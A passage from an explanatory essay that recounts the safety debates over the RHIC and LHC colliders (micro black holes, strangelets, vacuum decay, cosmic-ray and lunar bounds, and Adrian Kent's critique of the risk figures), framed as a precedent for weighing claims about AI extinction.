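# The Large Hadron Collider doomsday fears as a precedent for judging claims of AI extinction

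## How a particle collider was supposed to endanger the Earth

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre ring-shaped tunnel under the French-Swiss border near Geneva. CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics, started it up in September 2008. Before then, a small number of people, a few with scientific training, warned that its collisions might create something that could destroy the planet, most famously a black hole. Physicists CERN had asked to study the danger said there was none. Several objectors went to court, but no court stopped the machine.

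*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson, 2009), a law-review article, describes how hard it would be for a judge to decide whether a collider may be switched on. A few people say it could destroy the Earth, its builders say it cannot, and hardly anyone else can follow the physics. Every possible expert witness has a stake in the result, either a career in physics or an interest in surviving. Stopping the collider could needlessly halt a great scientific project, but letting it run could destroy the Earth. Johnson expected similar cases and named intelligent machines as one possible source.

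Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since used the collider as a comparison. The philosopher Derek Leben began *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, an essay on the risks of AI, with the lawsuit over the black hole, and called the objection "almost laughable". Some AI researchers now believe that their field could cause human extinction. Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) that this fear had spread from the laboratories into general debate by September 2026. If the collider scare is a good guide, the fear may be one more false alarm about new technology. How good a guide it is depends largely on what the objectors feared and how physicists ruled it out.

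### The collider and its owners

A collider drives two beams of particles in opposite directions and steers them into each other. When two particles meet head-on, the energy of their motion can turn into new particles. Most of these fall apart almost at once, and physicists work out what they were from the debris. The LHC usually collides protons, but for part of its running time it collides the nuclei of heavy atoms such as lead. Superconducting magnets, kept colder than outer space, bend the beams around the ring. The beams travel at close to the speed of light and cross at four points, each inside a large detector. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* compares making the particles meet to firing two needles at each other from 10 kilometres apart. The LHC's best-known result is the 2012 discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle theorists had predicted in 1964. CERN shut the collider down in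 the summer of 2026 to rebuild it and plans to run the upgraded version from 2030.

Physicists measure the energy of a collision in electronvolts. One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when it crosses an electric potential of one volt, and a teraelectronvolt (TeV) is a million million electronvolts. Engineers designed the LHC for proton collisions of 14 TeV, and it has reached 13.6 TeV. This is very little energy by everyday standards, since 1 TeV is about the energy of a flying mosquito, according to CERN's *LHC Glossary*. The collider is remarkable because it concentrates that energy into a space about a million million times smaller than a mosquito.

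Some of the early alarm came from confusing total energy with concentrated energy. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues addressed this in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, which examined similar fears raised in 1999 about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, New York. They pointed out that if total energy were what mattered, hitting a fastball would be far more dangerous than any accelerator experiment. Only energy packed into a very small volume could set off anything exotic.

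CERN is an intergovernmental organisation. Twelve European states signed its founding convention in 1953, and CERN's *Our Member States* lists 25 members today. Article II of the convention, reproduced in the legal database Tax-Fin-Lex, limits CERN to pure research, bars it from military work and requires it to make its results public. Its highest authority is the CERN Council. Each member state sends two delegates, one for its government and one for its scientists, and has one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, though the Council aims for near-unanimity, as CERN's *Our Governance* explains. The Council appoints the director-general, who runs the laboratory, and takes advice from a Scientific Policy Committee of eminent scientists. The Council voted to build the LHC in December 1994.

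CERN also has immunity from legal process in its host countries, Switzerland and France, under separate agreements. Its legal counsel, Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, explained why in a CERN Bulletin interview, *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities*. She said that governments set up such a body to do together what none could do alone, and that interference by any one of them would threaten its independence. She added that CERN did not work in a legal vacuum, because it had to settle its disputes by other means. For instance, outside experts decide disputes with contractors, and an international tribunal hears complaints from staff.

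Another treaty, signed in 2004, offered CERN similar protection in its other member states. The text, which the UK government presented to Parliament as the *Protocol on the Privileges and Immunities* (2007), contains a few exceptions. The Council may waive immunity in a particular case, and anyone with a claim over an accident involving a CERN vehicle may sue. There is no exception for a person who thinks an experiment is too dangerous to run. CERN must provide some way of settling claims for damage it has caused, but this would not help if the damage killed everyone who could make a claim.

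### Micro black holes

A black hole is a region where gravity is so strong that not even light can escape. The ones astronomers know best form when very large stars collapse, and they are heavier than the Sun. The objectors feared that two colliding protons might form a micro black hole, smaller than an atom. It would sink into the Earth and grow by swallowing matter until it had consumed the whole planet.

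According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make a black hole, because the gravitational pull between two protons is far too weak. The possibility came from physicists who were trying to explain why gravity is so weak that a fridge magnet can hold up a paper clip against the pull of the whole planet. One proposed explanation is that gravity spreads into extra dimensions of space that people cannot see. CERN's *Extra dimensions, gravitons, and tiny black holes* illustrates this with a tightrope, on which a walker can move only forwards and backwards but an ant can also walk around the rope. People would likewise fail to notice a dimension curled up smaller than an atom. In this theory, gravity is strong at very short range and seems weak only after it has spread out. CMS, one of the teams that run the LHC's detectors, has explained that two particles that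 came close enough might feel gravity's full strength and form a black hole. The objectors' fears therefore relied on the same speculative theories that made the collider exciting to some physicists.

Those theories also imply that a micro black hole would disappear through Hawking radiation before it could swallow anything. In the 1970s the British physicist Stephen Hawking worked out that black holes should give off particles. In quantum theory, pairs of particles and antiparticles form near the edge of a black hole. One can fall in while the other escapes, carrying away energy that comes from the black hole's mass. The smaller the black hole, the faster it shrinks. A black hole with the mass of a star would last far longer than the present age of the universe, but a micro black hole at the LHC would be gone in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds.

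*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) reported a broad consensus that Hawking radiation is real, but no direct evidence, because no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it. Five physicists, the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), wrote the review for CERN. They also gave an argument for black hole decay that does not depend on Hawking radiation. If the particles inside two protons can combine into a black hole, then by ordinary quantum mechanics the hole can decay into the same kinds of particle, and should do so very quickly.

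For a micro black hole to destroy the Earth, extra dimensions would have to exist and make gravity strong at the LHC's energies. The hole would have to be stable, contrary to both Hawking's prediction and the ordinary quantum argument. It would also have to stay inside the Earth instead of flying off into space, and grow fast enough to matter. Ellis and colleagues reported that in theories with seven or more dimensions (counting time as one), a trapped hole would grow so slowly that the Earth would survive for billions of years. With only five or six, it could grow much faster, so the case for safety needed evidence from stars.

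### Strangelets

Protons and neutrons are made of the two lightest types of quark, "up" and "down". Particles that contain a heavier type, the strange quark, normally decay within about a billionth of a second. Some theorists have speculated, however, that matter with roughly equal numbers of up, down and strange quarks might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of this "strange matter" would be a strangelet. The fear was that a strangelet would convert any nucleus it touched into more strange matter, growing until it had converted the planet. This worry applies mainly to collisions between heavy nuclei, which bring hundreds of quarks together at once.

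Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions for such a disaster:

- Strange matter must be stable in bulk without the enormous pressure found inside a neutron star.
- Very small strangelets must also be stable, or at least long-lived, because a collider could not make large ones.
- A collision between heavy nuclei must be able to produce one.
- The strangelet must carry a negative electric charge. Nuclei are positive, so they would repel a positive strangelet and attract a negative one.

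They thought all four unlikely, and knew of no plausible reason to expect a strangelet to have a negative charge, let alone to expect a collider to produce one. A strangelet would have to hold together in debris hotter than a trillion degrees, and Ellis and colleagues compared the chance of that to the chance of making an ice cube in a furnace.

This argument is reassuring because several improbable conditions would all have to hold for a disaster to happen, not because physics flatly forbids one. Ellis and colleagues conceded that nobody had rigorously proved that a stable strangelet must be positively charged. The argument is strongest when the reasons for doubting each condition are independent, but several of those reasons rely on the same theory, which describes the force between quarks. Jaffe and colleagues regarded that theory as fully established but admitted that physicists' ability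 to calculate complicated cases with it was imperfect. They therefore trusted it only where it gave a safety margin of many orders of magnitude, which they believed it did here.

### Decay of the vacuum

In physics, empty space has a structure and could in principle exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or ice. Some physicists have suggested that its present state may not be the one with the lowest energy. Space would then resemble water that has cooled below freezing point without turning to ice. A violent enough disturbance might create a bubble of the lower-energy state, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, on Earth and far beyond.

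A collider could start a bubble only if the present vacuum were unstable in this way and the collider concentrated enough energy. Jaffe and colleagues said that theory strongly suggested a bubble would need far higher concentrations of energy than RHIC could supply. But they said theory alone could not give a watertight limit, so they turned to observation.

### Magnetic monopoles

Every known magnet has a north and a south pole, and cutting one in half produces two smaller magnets that each have both. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with just one pole. Nobody has found any, but they appear in some theories meant to unite the forces of nature. In some of these, a monopole can make protons and neutrons break apart without being used up, so it could destroy one nucleus after another.

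The monopoles in those theories have a mass equivalent to at least 10¹⁵ gigaelectronvolts, about seventy billion times the energy of an LHC collision. The danger therefore requires a much lighter monopole with the same destructive property, which the theories give no reason to expect. It would also have to destroy matter quickly, but an earlier CERN study, published in 2003, had estimated that a monopole passing through the Earth would destroy about a microgram.

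### The cosmic-ray argument

Cosmic rays are particles from space, and some strike the atmosphere with far more energy than any accelerator can give. These impacts are collisions of the kind the LHC produces, at equal or greater energy, and over billions of years there have been far more of them than CERN could ever arrange. Cosmic rays also strike the Moon, the Sun and every other star. If such collisions made objects that could consume a planet, planets and stars should be missing. The argument is attractive because it does not require anyone to know whether extra dimensions exist or how strange matter behaves. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* uses it as part of its reply to fears about black holes, the vacuum and monopoles. Its reply on strangelets rests instead on RHIC, where physicists had searched for them for eight years without detecting any, and on reasons to think that the LHC is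 even less likely to make them.

The cosmic-ray argument works best against vacuum decay. The decay would spread as a bubble expanding at the speed of light, so one that started close enough and long enough ago would already have destroyed the Earth, however fast the colliding particles were moving.

The Earth's survival of cosmic-ray collisions does not show that a stable, electrically neutral black hole made in the LHC would be harmless. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision produces keeps moving at great speed, and a neutral black hole could pass straight through the Earth. In the LHC, two beams meet head-on and their motions cancel, so a new particle can emerge slowly, and a neutral black hole might stay inside the Earth. A stable black hole with an electric charge would stop inside the Earth in either case, because matter would slow it down. To address the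 neutral case, CERN's physicists had to look to white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and which astronomers can see still exist. They did not fully work out that part of the argument until 2008.

### A small chance of losing everything

Scientists had checked for catastrophe before. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* recounts that before the first atomic test, Trinity, in 1945, the physicist Hans Bethe calculated that the explosion was almost certain not to set fire to the atmosphere. In 1975 biologists agreed on safeguards for recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. One of their leaders, Paul Berg, later said that they had overestimated the risk but "had no data as a basis for deciding", according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*.

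Bethe's "almost" raises the question of how small a chance is small enough. One common way to answer it is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. Its expected loss is 8,000 deaths, the same as if it were certain to kill 8,000 people, and few people would approve an experiment with that expected loss. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected loss falls to less than a hundredth of a death. A great deal therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-trillion chance. The expected loss is larger still if we also count the generations that would never be born.

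Jaffe and colleagues gave some upper limits on the probability of disaster at Brookhaven. They did not try to say what limit would be acceptable, or to weigh the probability against the severity of the outcome, because they believed the physics excluded a disaster "beyond any reasonable level of concern".

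## 1999 to 2000: the Brookhaven collider and the first safety reviews

Physicists asked whether RHIC could destroy the world well before the public did. In 1983, when the collider was only a proposal, Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether it might make the vacuum decay. They estimated how many similar cosmic-ray collisions had happened near enough and long enough ago for a bubble of new vacuum to have reached the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues, who later updated the work, put the number at about 10⁴⁷ for collisions between iron nuclei. Experimenters expected RHIC to make about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing RHIC's total by the cosmic-ray total gives an upper limit of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance of disaster. RHIC would use gold nuclei, which are much rarer in cosmic rays than iron, and for gold the limit is 2 × 10⁻²⁶. AI Impacts has doubted this argument, because only people in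 a universe that had survived could count the collisions.

### A letter and a reply

The public alarm began on the letters page of Scientific American after the magazine published "A Little Big Bang", an article about RHIC, in March 1999. The collider would smash gold nuclei together to make a quark-gluon plasma, a hot soup of quarks and the gluons that bind them. This plasma is thought to have filled the universe just after the Big Bang. The magazine later recalled that worried readers had "inundated" it with mail.

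Held's *Re* (1999), a post to a physics mailing list, reproduced the letters from the July issue. In one, a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC might make a miniature black hole that would sink to the centre of the Earth and consume it. He calculated that the collider did not have enough energy, but said his calculations might be wrong. He wrote that the only way to find the true threshold was to build a collider and do the experiment.

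The magazine asked Frank Wilczek, a theoretical physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, to reply. Wilczek dismissed black holes because RHIC's collisions would come nowhere near producing strong gravity. But he added that there was a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC would make strangelets, and compared the worry about them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes any water it touches. He said this disaster was not plausible either, because strangelets, if they existed at all, would be very small and "not aggressive". Wagner had not mentioned strangelets, so Wilczek, while trying to calm readers, had introduced them to a more credible danger than black holes.

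Wilczek had also used the cosmic-ray argument. Wagner (1999) answered it online that month in *Rebuttal to Letter in Scientific American*, objecting that reports of cosmic rays with enough energy to match RHIC were very rare and imprecise. He added that strangelets would probably need liquid helium, which cools the collider's magnets, before they could start to grow. The first objection was weak. In their own study of RHIC that autumn, physicists at CERN noted that the required energy, about 4,000 TeV, is modest for a cosmic ray.

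On 18 July the Sunday Times of London ran the headline "Big Bang Machine Could Destroy Earth". Brookhaven received calls and emails from around the world, although the collider had not yet produced any collisions. According to a Newsday report that Held also reproduced, one journalist asked whether the collider had made a black hole that swallowed John F. Kennedy Jr.'s plane, which had just disappeared on a flight past Long Island.

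Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, issued a statement the next day saying that scientists had examined the question and found "no chance" of disaster, and that he had asked experts to write a report on it. A member of the public emailed the laboratory to ask why it needed a report if there was no chance. Marburger explained in *First RHIC End-of-Run Party* (1999), an issue of Brookhaven National Laboratory's staff bulletin, that the arguments for safety already existed but he wanted outside experts to review them in one document. This was reasonable, but it means that he had announced the answer before the experts began their review.

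### The Brookhaven committee

Marburger chose four physicists: Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Jack Sandweiss of Yale, and Wilczek. None worked at Brookhaven, but Wilczek had already given his opinion on the risk in print, and Jaffe, who had helped to develop the theory of strangelets, had told Newsday that the idea of a catastrophe was "preposterous". All four received research money from the US Department of Energy, which oversaw the collider.

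The department approved the start of operations on 12 August, while the committee was still at work. The machine had only circulated beams and was not due to begin its experiments until December, so the approval was less reckless than it sounds. The committee finished at the end of September, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced the result on 6 October. Jaffe and colleagues later revised the report for a physics journal, and some of their changes proved important.

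The committee calculated a number that equals 1 when matter is dense enough to form a black hole. They generously assumed that all the energy of a collision would end up inside a space a hundred times thinner than a nucleus. The result was 10⁻²², too small for them to bother refining. A second number, for the quantum effects of gravity, came to about 10⁻³⁴. More powerful accelerators would raise it, but they considered a value anywhere near 1 "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Both calculations assume that gravity follows the ordinary law at tiny distances. *The Black Hole Case* had been written with later theories in mind, and another law article, *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), says that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions on which Wilczek had ruled out black holes at accelerators of that era.

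The committee took strangelets more seriously. It described how a negatively charged strangelet could grow by attracting and absorbing an ordinary nucleus. That would make the strangelet positive, so it would stop absorbing nuclei and start capturing electrons until it was negative again and could absorb another nucleus. The committee thought of several ways this might stop by itself, but could not show that any of them would happen. The committee wrote that it knew of "no absolute barrier" to the growth of a dangerous strangelet if one existed and RHIC made it.

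The case for safety therefore depended heavily on showing that RHIC could not make one. The committee used a model based on earlier experiments, in which fragments of a collision stick together to form larger clumps. Each extra baryon (a proton, neutron or similar particle) makes a clump about 50 times rarer, and each strange quark makes it about five times rarer again. They applied this to a strangelet with 20 baryons and a charge of −1, which would contain 22 strange quarks. Collisions easily make clumps of two baryons, so there are 18 more to add:

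0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

If one collision in 10⁴⁶ produced a strangelet, the chance that RHIC would make one in ten years was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The committee considered this too high, because the model left out the difficulty of rearranging ordinary particles into strange matter. Theory and data also indicated that strangelets should be harder to make at higher energies, and searches at earlier, lower-energy accelerators had found none.

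These reasons are strong, but they rely on extrapolating from a model of ordinary clumps to a kind of matter nobody has seen. The committee looked to the Moon for evidence that would depend less on such models.

### What the Moon's survival shows

The Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its surface directly, and its soil contains a lot of iron. Jaffe and colleagues calculated that fast iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei in the soil about 60 billion times a second, or about 10²⁸ times over the Moon's lifetime of roughly 5 billion years. If one of those collisions had left a dangerous strangelet at rest on the surface, the Moon would now be a ball of strange matter.

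To turn this into a limit for RHIC, the committee had to decide which lunar collisions were similar enough to count. RHIC would collide gold with gold, but gold is too rare on the Moon to provide a useful target. The committee also had to estimate how many strangelets would survive, because a strangelet made on the Moon would usually be moving fast and would probably break up against other nuclei before it came to rest. It assumed a range of speeds it considered realistic, took a pessimistic case from that range, and reduced the number of useful collisions by a factor of a million.

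The limit is then the number of collisions planned for RHIC, 2 × 10¹¹, divided by the number of useful collisions on the Moon. It varies enormously with what one counts:

| Collisions counted on the Moon | Total over its lifetime | Total after allowing for break-up | Upper limit on the chance of disaster in ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
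| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei (such as gold) on iron, at the older accelerator's energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Very heavy nuclei on iron, at RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | No useful limit |

The committee preferred the figure of 1 in 50 billion because it believed that iron was heavy enough and that lower energies favoured strangelets. But the collisions most like RHIC's provide no assurance of safety. Using the more reassuring figures requires trusting some of the theory that the argument from the Moon's survival was supposed to make unnecessary.

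Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, pressed this point in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000). The committee had said that defeating the lunar argument required "bizarre" assumptions about the speed of strangelets. Kent replied that the argument would also fail for a simpler reason, if collisions between gold nuclei made dangerous strangelets and collisions involving iron did not. He did not think this likely, but he objected that anyone who claims a risk is below 1 in 500,000 must be at least that confident in every assumption behind the claim, and that the committee had not tried to show it was.

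### A limit from exploding stars

That autumn, three physicists at CERN published a separate study, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999). They looked for a limit on the risk that would hold under the worst assumptions they could think of. The Brookhaven committee held that theory alone could exclude a disaster. Dar and colleagues found it very hard to imagine how a strangelet could form at RHIC and survive, but said that existing theory could not settle the question.

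Dar and colleagues also distrusted the lunar argument. Strangelets might form only at the centre of a collision, sharing the average motion of the two nuclei. Because RHIC's beams meet head-on, a strangelet made there would then be almost at rest, but one made on the Moon would fly off at nearly the speed of light and smash into other nuclei. The Moon could therefore survive indefinitely even if RHIC were dangerous. Dar and colleagues said that strangelets forming only in this way was completely contrary to what physicists expected, but they wanted an argument that covered the possibility.

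What they needed was a natural version of a collider, and they found it in the space between the stars, where two cosmic rays occasionally meet head-on. Their argument ran as follows:

1. Some of these collisions have nearly equal energies on both sides, so any strangelet they made would be slow enough to survive.
2. The strangelet would drift in the surrounding gas until the gas collapsed into a new star.
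3. It would then consume the star, releasing at least as much energy as the visible explosion of a supernova.
4. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. If strangelets were causing many more, astronomers would have noticed.

From this they calculated that at most one RHIC collision in 10¹⁹ could make a dangerous strangelet. At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, RHIC would need 500 million years to reach that number. Their "extremely conservative conclusion" was that it was safe to run RHIC for that long. They also considered strangelets that consumed stars too slowly to cause an explosion. On the most pessimistic assumptions, the limit became a hundred times weaker, and they declared RHIC safe for five million years.

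For the planned ten years, the main limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million. In the slow case, the limit is 1 in 500,000.

This argument also had a gap. A strangelet made in space must last for millions of years to end up in a star, but one made at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in matter and begin to grow. Strangelets that lived longer than that but much less than millions of years could threaten the Earth without ever destroying a star. Jaffe and colleagues accepted this in their revised paper, and thanked both Kent and Wagner for correspondence on the subject. They thought such a lifetime "highly contrived" and pointed out that the lunar argument would still apply to short-lived strangelets, but they conceded that no limit based purely on observation was totally satisfactory. The gap removes the reassurance that the limit was supposed to give,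 although, as they also said, finding it does not make a disaster more likely.

The CERN physicists had conflicting interests. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, CERN was also studying heavy-ion collisions and could have benefited from a delay at RHIC. But Johnson observed that CERN planned similar collisions at the LHC, so its physicists were not necessarily selfless in defending RHIC. Dar and colleagues also considered the planned LHC collisions, where the higher energy made their safety margin about 53,000 times smaller, and they advised finding better arguments before the LHC ran.

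### Why a small limit may be too large

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) mainly criticized what the two groups said about their numbers, showing that both had misunderstood how much safety their limits provided.

The claim about 500 million years was the simplest mistake. If the risk were as high as the limit allowed, RHIC would make on average one dangerous strangelet over 500 million years, and the chance of making at least one would be about 63 per cent. Nobody would normally call such a run safe. The calculation shows only that a disaster would be unlikely near the beginning.

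The Brookhaven committee had made a similar mistake in the first version of its report. The lunar limits in that version were ten times weaker than in the final one, and the committee described one of them, 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent remarked that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth.

In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed how four distinguished physicists could have written this. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. The Moon's survival therefore looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if the chance of disaster at RHIC is 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays should have made only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and its chance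 of surviving would be 37 per cent (e⁻¹). So the Moon's survival is poor evidence against a risk that small.

Kent then asked how small a limit would have to be. He multiplied Dar and colleagues' 1 in 50 million by the world's population at the time:

1/50,000,000 × 6,000,000,000 = 120 expected deaths

The weakest limit in the Brookhaven committee's final version, 1 in 100,000, gives 60,000.

The figure of 120 deaths comes from an upper bound on RHIC's risk, not from Kent's estimate of it. An upper bound is the largest risk that the evidence has not ruled out. The real risk could be anywhere below it, and Kent said the risk was exactly zero if current theory was right. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the risk is that large. Kent doubted that any government would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and by the usual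 principles of risk analysis, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad.

Kent compared this with British rules for nuclear waste disposal, which required operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it was below one in a million a year. Such an accident might typically kill about five people. Scaling the rule up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year for a global catastrophe. Counting future generations lowers the limit to 10⁻²², assuming about ten billion people are alive at any time for the next billion years. Kent admitted that including future lives was controversial.

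One reply to Kent was that he had counted the experiment's possible harms and ignored its benefits, which might include discoveries that save lives. Kent accepted that benefits could justify a risk, a calculation the American judge Richard Posner later attempted, but said they could not make the risk negligible, which is how the laboratories had described it to the public. People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed another reply, the "asteroid test". An asteroid impact might cause human extinction with a probability of around one in a billion a year, so perhaps people should tolerate an artificial risk smaller than that. Dar and colleagues' main limit works out at two in a billion a year, so it would narrowly fail even this test. Kent rejected the test itself, arguing that although everyone will die of something, this would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people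 a year who had never agreed to the risk.

Kent's argument weakens the CERN study much more than the Brookhaven report. Dar and colleagues had deliberately avoided relying on theory, so without their limit they had little left to support their conclusion. The Brookhaven committee still had its theoretical case, which Kent chose not to examine. He accepted that this case might be good enough, but said Brookhaven had originally made a different one to the public.

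People continued to cite the figure of 1 in 50 million after the argument about its meaning had ended. Rees, who had worked on vacuum decay with Hut, used it in his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. During the alarm over the LHC in 2008, he said that the book had been "misquoted in one or two places" and referred people to CERN's latest safety study. At least one later account has reversed the figure's meaning, presenting 1 in 50 million as the minimum risk.

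### Complaints about candour

Francesco Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist, thought the studies had problems beyond mistakes in probability. He had been secretary general of Pugwash, an organisation of scientists that campaigns against nuclear weapons, and had accepted the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize on its behalf. In a paper published in 2000, which Johnson quotes, Calogero wrote that the studies sometimes seemed to him "biased towards allaying fears". He was also disturbed by a "lack of candour" among physicists, including friends he had spoken to privately about the matter. He said he understood their motives, but most of them seemed to care more about how their words would affect public relations than about presenting the facts objectively.

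Outsiders cannot check the private conversations Calogero reported, but the changes to Brookhaven's report give his complaint some support. The original conclusion, which Physics Today quoted in January 2000, was that "existing empirical evidence, compelling theoretical arguments, or both" firmly excluded a disaster. After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues put established physical laws first and no longer treated the observations as central. They removed the phrase about a comfortable margin and declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable. They also argued against demands for a worst-case analysis, because nobody can set any limit if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

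Kent regarded the revised paper as an adequate scientific response. But he was troubled that Brookhaven, as far as he knew, had never sought new authorisation based on it or drawn the public's attention to it. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the original version.

Álvaro De Rújula of the CERN group answered critics by telling New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit on the probability by the world's population. The result would be absurd as a forecast of deaths, but Kent had used it to judge whether the limit was low enough, and De Rújula's reply does not address that.

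Kent wanted governments to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to consult experts with no stake in it. He also recommended appointing two teams, one to argue that an experiment was safe and another to look for flaws. He had taken the second role himself, with some financial support from CERN.

### Wagner goes to court

Meanwhile, Wagner sued in federal courts in San Francisco and New York to stop RHIC from reaching full energy. The New York court dismissed his case because it considered San Francisco the proper place to hear it. The San Francisco court dismissed the case there too, but left him free to file again if he found new information. RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in June 2000. Wagner sued again in 2008, this time over the LHC.

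## 2001 to 2008: how CERN's case for safety was built and rebuilt

When RHIC began collisions in 2000, physicists did not expect any accelerator to make a black hole. The Brookhaven committee had assumed in its calculation that gravity follows the same law at tiny distances as between planets. In 2001 two pairs of theorists dropped that assumption and found that the LHC, which CERN was already building, might make black holes in large numbers.

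### Black hole factories

Steven Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Scott Thomas predicted in "High energy colliders as black hole factories" that particle colliders could produce black holes. Savas Dimopoulos of Stanford and Greg Landsberg of Brown made similar predictions at about the same time. Both pairs used theories in which space has extra dimensions. Under ordinary gravity, two particles would need around 10¹⁶ TeV to form a black hole. If the extra dimensions have the right size or shape, a few TeV could be enough. According to Johnson, Giddings suggested that the LHC might then produce one black hole every second.

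The theorists expected each black hole to burst at once into a spray of ordinary particles, so neither paper was a warning. The spray would have been the first evidence of extra dimensions.

Later estimates of the rate were much lower. A proton's energy is divided among the quarks and gluons inside it, so few collisions concentrate enough energy at one point. Park (2008), in *Black Holes at the LHC*, reviewed the research since 2002 and explained that theorists could describe a black hole reliably only if its mass was well above the minimum, often five times as high, and few collisions meet that condition. In one version of the theory, Park expected about a hundred black holes in a year of running, compared with about ten million at a rate of one a second. Although the lower rate mattered a great deal for detecting black holes, it made little difference to the safety concern, because a single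 stable one might be enough to cause a disaster.

### The 2003 review and its weak point

By June 2002 CERN's director-general had asked six physicists to study the dangers of the LHC's heavy-ion collisions. CERN described this panel, the LHC Safety Study Group, as independent, although Johnson points out that one of the six worked at CERN. In its 2003 report, the panel agreed that the hazards needed a fresh look because of the new theories, and that if those theories were right, black holes "will be produced". It concluded that the black holes would disappear through Hawking radiation and so did not present "a conceivable risk".

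This made the safety of black holes depend on an effect that nobody had observed. In the same year Adam Helfer, a mathematician at the University of Missouri, argued that the prediction of Hawking radiation relied on "dubious assumptions" and that physicists should take seriously the possibility that small black holes do not radiate. Few physicists did, but in 2004 William Unruh of the University of British Columbia, whose work had helped to establish Hawking radiation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit it.

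Their doubts were about Hawking's derivation. Radiation loses energy as it climbs away from a black hole, so its frequency rises without limit when traced back towards the edge. The derivation therefore relies on frequencies too high for any existing theory of gravity to be trusted. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical Implications of Hypothetical Stable TeV-Scale Black Holes*, accepted that this was a flaw but replied that physicists had since derived the radiation in several other ways. Some of these derivations never use such high frequencies, and in others the radiation persists even when the physics at very short distances is changed. Theory also predicts a close equivalent of Hawking's effect in fluids with a boundary that sound cannot cross.

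Walter Wagner, who had written to Scientific American about RHIC, cited Unruh's paper as evidence against CERN. Unruh told the New York Times that the critics had missed the point, and that physics "would really, really have to be weird" for black holes not to evaporate. In the abstract of a 2007 talk, he called Hawking's original derivation "nonsense" but the effect "almost certainly right". These views are consistent, since a faulty derivation can lead to a correct result. Critics could not fairly cite Unruh to show that the LHC was dangerous. But "almost certainly" is weak reassurance when the Earth could be destroyed, and CERN had no other published argument for safety if a black hole failed to evaporate.

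### Counting nature's collisions

In 2007, with the LHC nearly finished and the public asking about its safety, CERN's management set up LSAG to update the 2003 review. The group relied much more on cosmic rays than that review had.

To compare them with the LHC, one has to allow for the fact that a cosmic ray strikes something almost stationary. Most of its energy then goes into carrying the debris forwards, and only a small part is available to make new particles. To match a head-on collision of 14 TeV, a proton from space needs an energy of 14² divided by twice the energy contained in a proton's mass, which is 0.00094 TeV:

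14² / (2 × 0.00094) ≈ 100,000 TeV, or 10¹⁷ electronvolts

Astronomers have detected cosmic rays with a thousand times that energy. Ellis and colleagues took the measured rate at which rays of at least 10¹⁷ electronvolts arrive, and multiplied it by the Earth's surface area and by its age of 4.5 billion years, which is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds:

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second × 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²² hits

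About 10¹⁷ proton collisions were expected in each of the LHC's two largest detectors over its planned life. On these figures, cosmic rays striking the Earth have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 full LHC programmes. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so they have produced the equivalent of about a billion programmes there. Across the visible universe, they produce the equivalent of more than 10¹³ programmes every second.

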